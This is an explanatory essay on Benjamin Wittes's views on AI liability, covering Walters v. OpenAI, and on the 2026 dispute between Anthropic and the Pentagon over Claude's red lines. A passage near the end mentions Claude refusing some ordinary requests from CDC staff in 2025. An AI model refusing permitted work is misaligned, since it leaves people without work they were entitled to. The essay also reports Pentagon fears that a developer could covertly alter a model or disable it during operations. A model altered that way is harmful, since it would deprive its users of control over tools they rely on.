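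The panel disagreed most about whom a victim should sue. Phillips said he would pursue the person who spread a false statement, because existing law already makes someone who repeats a defamatory claim as liable as its author. Wittes, taking the client's position, asked why a plaintiff's lawyer would not be more interested in OpenAI or Google, which had generated the material and had almost unlimited money, than in "a troll in his basement". Phillips replied that holding the developer liable was a difficult question. Much would depend, he said, on whether the plaintiff had to prove negligence or the harder standard of actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. He later said that liability for every mistake could kill the technology.

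Victims have reason to sue a rich defendant, but wealth is not a ground for liability. Citron and Wittes had themselves opposed holding internet providers liable merely for their "deep pockets". The stronger part of Wittes's argument is that the AI developer's system wrote the harmful text, whereas Twitter's and Omegle's systems did not.

Jain pointed out that "the developer" may be several companies. One supplies the training data, another builds the model, a third builds an application on it and a fourth offers the application to the public. A false statement about a person might come from bad data or from a fault in the model. A court would have to work out which before it could divide the responsibility, and Wittes offered no rule for this.

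Wittes did identify a different gap. Fraud requires intent, and he said that language models have none. If two people fake an image of a celebrity endorsing a candidate, a court can ask whether they meant to trick voters and whether they profited, but if one person makes the image with an AI system, there is no second conspirator. That person may still have the necessary intent, so the gap is widest when the person is honest. An audience member described someone who asks a chatbot for proof of election fraud, receives a convincing fake photograph and shares it in good faith. Wittes said nobody had "the slightest clue" who the bad-faith actor would be. Phillips thought that spreading such material without checking it could still be negligent.

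Wittes also distinguished two uses of the technology. In the first, which he thought was the usual one in 2024, a chatbot gives text to a person, who is responsible for it if they publish it. In the second, the machine's output goes directly to the public. His example was Google's AI answers to searches, which he imagined growing into a newspaper written separately for each reader. He was unsure who the publisher of such a newspaper would be, or whether a reader's request would make the result count as content the reader had submitted. He thought that if such a system injured many people, the country would need to think hard about the law governing it.

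Wittes wanted regulation to start with the harassment of teenagers partly because he had studied sextortion, in which an abuser threatens to release sexual images of the victim. He contrasted a presidential candidate, who has vast sums to spend answering a fake video, with a 15-year-old who may be at risk of suicide. Damages are a poor remedy for such a child if the only defendant is a schoolmate. A case now in a New York federal court, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, may show whether victims can hold the developer liable. According to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images when users asked it to.

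### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Phillips told the panel about a Georgia lawsuit that might begin to answer these questions. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents on the internet, but later in the conversation it described the case as a suit accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the real case. Riehl found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation a month later.

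No website or user had accused Walters of anything, so on the reasoning of all three panellists, Section 230 should not have applied. OpenAI did not test this. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites no federal statute and argues that the result would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog. Wittes had drawn a similar comparison in his essay on machine speech. If OpenAI has a newspaper's right to speak, it should also be as exposed to defamation suits as a newspaper is, a consequence Wittes did not spell out in that essay.

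Walters also had to show that OpenAI had published the accusation. In defamation law, telling one other person is enough, and Walters (2025) argued in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that OpenAI had told Riehl. Judge Tracie Cason compared OpenAI's conduct with that of a reasonable publisher in its position, but rejected the claim on grounds other than publication. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order of 19 May 2025 at length.

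Her first ground was that the output did not state "actual facts" about Walters as a reader in Riehl's position would understand it. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes, knew from experience that it invented things, and did not believe the accusation. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who first admits that the story may be untrue, and argued that a few disclaimers should not defeat a libel claim. The comparison has some force, because someone less familiar with chatbots might have believed the accusation despite the warnings. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are always enough, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed.

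The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would produce falsehoods. Cason answered that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

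As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI's warnings proved the company knew it was circulating falsehoods. Cason wanted evidence about this particular output, and AEI quotes her finding that nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing the output would probably be false. The difficulty Wittes had described for fraud therefore arose in defamation too, because the court had to look for a state of mind among employees who had never seen the text.

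The third ground was damage. Walters admitted he had suffered none, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages. OpenAI won the case. ABA Journal reported that Walters's lawyer was considering his options, and the lawyers on Law Disrupted think the reasoning about warnings might not survive an appeal.

The result is weak evidence of how a stronger claim would fare. Suppose a private person lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false accusation. That plaintiff could show damage, would normally have to prove only negligence, and could argue that the employer took the statement as fact. Wittes's argument for suing the developer is strongest in such a case, because the employer may have acted honestly and there is no malicious user to sue.

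Cason's treatment of negligence resembles the reasonable steps standard, but Wittes has not applied that standard to AI, so applying it here is an inference. It would not transfer directly, because the 2017 amendment sets a condition for immunity over other people's content, and a company has no such immunity to lose if its chatbot's output counts as its own. The underlying test could still help a court decide whether a developer had been careless. A company that learned of the indirect requests Gaumond used and did nothing would resemble Omegle, while one that quickly fixed the problem would be more like Twitter. If courts borrowed the whole scheme, the burden of proof would also change. Walters lost on negligence because he had no evidence of what reasonable care required, but Citron and Wittes would make the company show that its steps were reasonable. OpenAI could probably have done so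 with its expert's testimony. Goldman notes that relying on industry practice is risky because OpenAI largely sets the standard and smaller firms may be unable to afford it.

A German court has since dealt with a system much closer to the one that worried Wittes. *AI Overviews and the Limits of the Search Safe Harbor* (Cofone, 2026) discusses a regional court's order holding Google responsible for apparent falsehoods about a Munich publishing house in the AI summaries above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the summaries were an expression of Google's own business. Cason had given great weight to similar warnings, but her case involved one sceptical reader in a private conversation, while Google had shown its summaries to the public.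 German law does not bind American courts, but the contrast suggests that Wittes's distinction between helping a person write and addressing the public is useful.

### A set of arguments

Wittes appears to have said little about AI liability since the panel. His AI columns in *Lawfare* in early 2026 are about Anthropic and the Pentagon. Most of the site's discussions of liability are by other people. In the episode *Large Language Negligence*, for example, Rozenshtein interviewed three scholars about negligence and Section 230.

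Wittes has offered a set of arguments, not a worked-out scheme. He has not said whether developers should pay only when they are careless or for all the harm their systems do. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented an error, the victim gets nothing under a negligence rule, while under strict liability the developer still pays, which was the result Cason refused to impose.

He is clearer that AI companies should not get the protection that online services had early on. In 2017 he and Citron acknowledged that strong protection from liability had made some sense while the internet was young and its future uncertain. In 2024 he rejected that reasoning for AI and said he would not mind if regulation slowed the technology somewhat.

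Others have drafted more definite rules. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbots sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three legal changes to hold companies responsible for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. Wittes has not endorsed either proposal.

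## AI in national security: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Wittes's two AI columns from March 2026 concern a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US military on condition that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted both conditions removed.

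The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two red lines were already in the usage policy for military work. They were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use.

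In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

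On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. His formal letter reached the company on 4 March. Five days later Anthropic sued in California and separately petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

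### The argument of *Stand With Anthropic*

Rozenshtein and Wittes published *Stand With Anthropic* on 2 March, based on little more than the two social media posts. They admit that rich AI companies make unsympathetic victims, but they argue that the government set out to destroy Anthropic for insisting on its rights under a contract the government had signed. They see no difference between this and the administration's attacks on Harvard, National Public Radio and several law firms. They think the aim was to punish Anthropic and frighten the other leading AI companies into compliance.

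They argue that the government may not legally call an American company a supply chain risk because it dislikes the terms on a product it is eager to use. They also argue that it may not impose a secondary boycott, which would punish other companies for dealing with Anthropic. They told readers to expect Anthropic "to prevail" when it went to court.

Their practical argument is that Anthropic is a young company that depends on business customers and investors, and either group may leave once the president has announced a blacklist, whatever a judge later rules. There is some evidence for this. Several law firms warned clients that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions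 or even billions of dollars. Those figures are Anthropic's own estimate, as a litigant, of what it might lose, so they are better evidence of fear among customers than of the size of the damage.

Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed the dispute in a *Lawfare Daily* podcast recorded the same day. Wittes argued that software differs from other military equipment because the customer buys a licence and accepts the maker's terms, whereas the Pentagon decides how to fly an F-16 once it has bought one. Rozenshtein agreed that conditions are standard, though he doubted that Microsoft forbids the military to plan an invasion in Word. Wittes's comparison rebuts the complaint that any condition is unprecedented. It is less helpful in defending conditions that affect military operations, which are the ones Hegseth objected to.

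The comparison with the law firms also fits some of the government's actions better than others. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, and a customer can normally stop buying. Wittes and Rozenshtein agreed that "civilized people" would have ended the matter by leaving the contract or letting it lapse. The boycott went much further, since it reached companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with defence. Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are also defence contractors. Hegseth's post, read literally, could have cut off that supply.

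### What OpenAI agreed to

Elon Musk's xAI quickly accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after Hegseth's post and said it had three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

Rozenshtein and Wittes concluded that the clauses OpenAI published added almost nothing to existing law. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the relevant policy is a directive that Hegseth can rewrite. The surveillance clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". That leaves room for monitoring with a few constraints, and for unlimited monitoring of anything the government considers public.

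They were less certain on the podcast. OpenAI staff had told critics that unpublished parts of the contract locked in the law as it stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later. Rozenshtein thought OpenAI might have won real limits, might be misleading the public, or might have understood the wording differently from the Pentagon. Wittes doubted that OpenAI's experienced national security lawyers had missed such a large gap. He suspected they had told the company it could advertise its red lines but not enforce them.

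The column leaves out OpenAI's reply that an unpublished clause ties the contract to current law. If the clause exists, Hegseth cannot weaken the limits by rewriting his directive, and that part of the criticism is wrong. The other part would still hold, because the contract would permit everything current law permits.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research institute outside the administration, supports the principle behind this accusation and filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI taking that business and keeping control over lawful military uses.

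Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official justification in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. He also cited Anthropic's statements to the press and a question one of its executives had asked about Claude's use in an operation. In a later declaration, he added that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line.

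The complaint about the telephone call is the most serious. A commander facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for a company in San Francisco to answer. But the call, as Michael described it, was a way to relax a restriction, and the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by negotiating the exceptions in advance or using another supplier for that work. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use the executive asked about.

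Rozenshtein said on the podcast that he was "very sympathetic" to the Pentagon's view that the military, not its contractors, should decide how to use its tools. He was uncomfortable with an unelected chief executive setting policy on surveillance and weapons, and equally uncomfortable with leaving it to Hegseth. He wanted Congress to write the rules, and thought Amodei would then find it much easier to accept "all lawful uses". He did not think any of this justified the designation. He later filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and has since joined the company.

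Thayer and Rozenshtein therefore agree that Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but they disagree about what the Pentagon could do next. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes a May hearing in which Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Wittes had already questioned that kind of claim on the podcast, noting that the Pentagon had called Claude a danger and then given itself six months to stop using it.

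### How the prediction fared

Anthropic has won in one court and lost in the other. Judge Rita Lin held a hearing in the California case in July, which Parloff (2026) covered live for *Lawfare* in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it notice and a chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the statute, Section 3252, allows.

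That statute is aimed at adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin took this to mean covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had retreated from Michael's claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left its distrust of Anthropic. Lin found even that hard to believe, because on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The government also conceded that Hegseth's boycott had no statutory basis.

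The Washington court considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, citing the active military conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

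In May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern has some basis, since in 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its staff's requests. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon had a special version and tested each new model before deploying it. Gaumond and Wittes had found in 2023 that OpenAI could not fully control what ChatGPT refused, so unpredictability is a reason for caution with every supplier and does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

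Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when the record of what Congress said points to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

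The prediction of 2 March has proved about half right. Wittes and Rozenshtein were right about the boycott, and a judge accepted their view that the designation was retaliation. They did not foresee the defeat in Washington. On the podcast, Rozenshtein had mentioned the 2018 Act but set it aside because it normally requires thirty days' notice and a multi-agency process. The Pentagon invoked urgent national security grounds to exclude Anthropic at once, and the majority allowed it. Rozenshtein had also guessed that the administration might lose interest within a few months, but it was still defending the designation in the autumn.

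### Autonomous weapons

On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, Wittes offered the company "friendly advice" in *Thinking About Anthropic's Red Lines*. He supported the lawsuit and was glad one AI company was trying to draw lines, but he was not sure Anthropic had drawn the right ones, or that anyone could tell where they were.

Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Anthropic's complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". Amodei had described fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack their targets with humans "out of the loop entirely". He thought current AI was too unreliable to power them, but he did not oppose them in principle. He said they might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon with the research.

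Wittes concluded that this half of the dispute was largely or entirely hypothetical. The military did not use such weapons, and he doubted that they would pass its legal review. If Anthropic objected only to using current technology to power deployed weapons, and the Pentagon had no such weapons for Claude to power, the red line might not forbid anything that anyone was doing.

That is a fair description of March 2026, but contracts also govern what a customer does later. The Pentagon was asking for permission in advance, and Hegseth could change the policy on human control during the life of an agreement, so a ban with no present use can still matter. Accepting the ban also required the Pentagon to give up little, at least until it wanted such a weapon.

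Wittes found defence against drones and missiles a harder case. A system that shoots down drones aims at machines, but falling debris regularly kills people. He asked whether Anthropic would really object to Claude running such a system with more autonomy than the weapons in Ukraine have. Amodei's wording leaves room to argue that a human is still in the loop, in some sense, if an operator watches the system and can halt it, even if nobody approves each shot. If the system must fire too fast for anyone to intervene, the operator's oversight is nominal, and Anthropic would have to say whether that is enough.

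### What counts as mass surveillance

Wittes thought the surveillance red line was a bigger problem, because the Pentagon presumably had uses in mind already. "Mass surveillance" is a campaigners' phrase with no settled meaning in American law. It might describe legal activities, such as filming road traffic from aircraft, as well as plainly illegal ones, such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants.

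Wittes considered two ways to borrow a definition from existing law. Anthropic could forbid only unlawful surveillance, but this would add nothing because the Pentagon was already asking only for lawful uses. Or it could limit Claude's role in communications surveillance to programmes that Congress had authorised by statute, excluding those that rest on Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. Wittes liked the logic of the second option but rejected it because it would not cover other data, such as a secret DNA database or a collection of medical records.

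His own proposal would stop Claude from helping to gather intelligence covertly, without a warrant or other legal process, when the aim is to collect bulk data on many Americans. It would cover satellite images and purchase records as well as messages, and would apply even if the collection were legal. It would not cover analysis of data the government already lawfully holds.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each. The programme is covert and vast, but Congress has authorised it and the law forbids targeting Americans, so Claude could take part under Wittes's test. The government may still collect messages that Americans write to a foreign target, but the test allows this because it is based on what the collection is intended to gather. The test would also allow a later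 search of the stored messages for an American's name, because that would count as analysis.

Cameras at the Pentagon film everyone who approaches and may match faces against pictures of known terrorists. Wittes plainly means to allow them, and they pass his test because they are not covert. His shortcut for identifying open collection works less well here. It presumes that collection is acceptable if the government acknowledges it and does it for purposes "other than intelligence, law enforcement, or defense", but guarding the Pentagon serves at least one of those excluded purposes. Wittes also needs to define "covert" for cases where the camera is visible but the face matching is secret.

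Public health data, such as records of vaccinations or the spread of a disease, is the easiest case. Health agencies collect it openly and for medical reasons, so Claude could help them collect and study it. The ban would apply to an intelligence agency secretly copying the same records in bulk, but Claude could search records that the agency obtained lawfully from the health department.

Data brokers sell records of where mobile phones have been, and a government agency can buy them without a warrant. Wittes does not discuss this case, though he asks about bulk purchase records and bank transactions. On his test, a secret purchase of millions of Americans' movements looks like forbidden collection. But the agency would need Claude, or something like it, only after the purchase, to work out which phone belongs to whom, where that person sleeps and whom they meet. Wittes would permit that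 analysis once the agency lawfully had the data.

The exemption for analysis may therefore give up much of what Anthropic was trying to protect. Wittes described the disputed uses as ones in which the Pentagon wanted to "acquire or process" data, but his proposal restricts only acquisition. In emails quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law had not anticipated. This most naturally means that AI makes it easy to draw conclusions from data that was previously too plentiful to examine. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, so the emails do not establish that the dispute was only about analysis.

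Courts sometimes exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. Wittes supported the exemption because he saw no reason for a similar rule to stop Claude from thinking about material it could not have helped to collect. He wanted Anthropic to keep Claude out of spying and leave the government's handling of its own files to others. He also argued that a ban on analysing any large dataset about Americans would stop useful work, such as mapping where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing.

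A narrower exemption could meet most of those concerns. Anthropic could allow Claude to analyze bulk data in general but forbid it to build profiles of individual Americans from data the government obtained in bulk without legal process. Claude could still help with the bombing map and the disease study, but it could not turn the broker's location file into a record of one person's life. The Pentagon would probably have resisted, since such profiling can be lawful.

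Wittes also admitted that no military contract would stop the immigration authorities from using Claude to find migrants. He proposed that Anthropic refuse to do business with those authorities at all. He expected that the company would have to define its terms much more precisely in court. Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour in California on grounds that did not depend on what either term meant, so the ruling did not provide the definitions Wittes had asked for.
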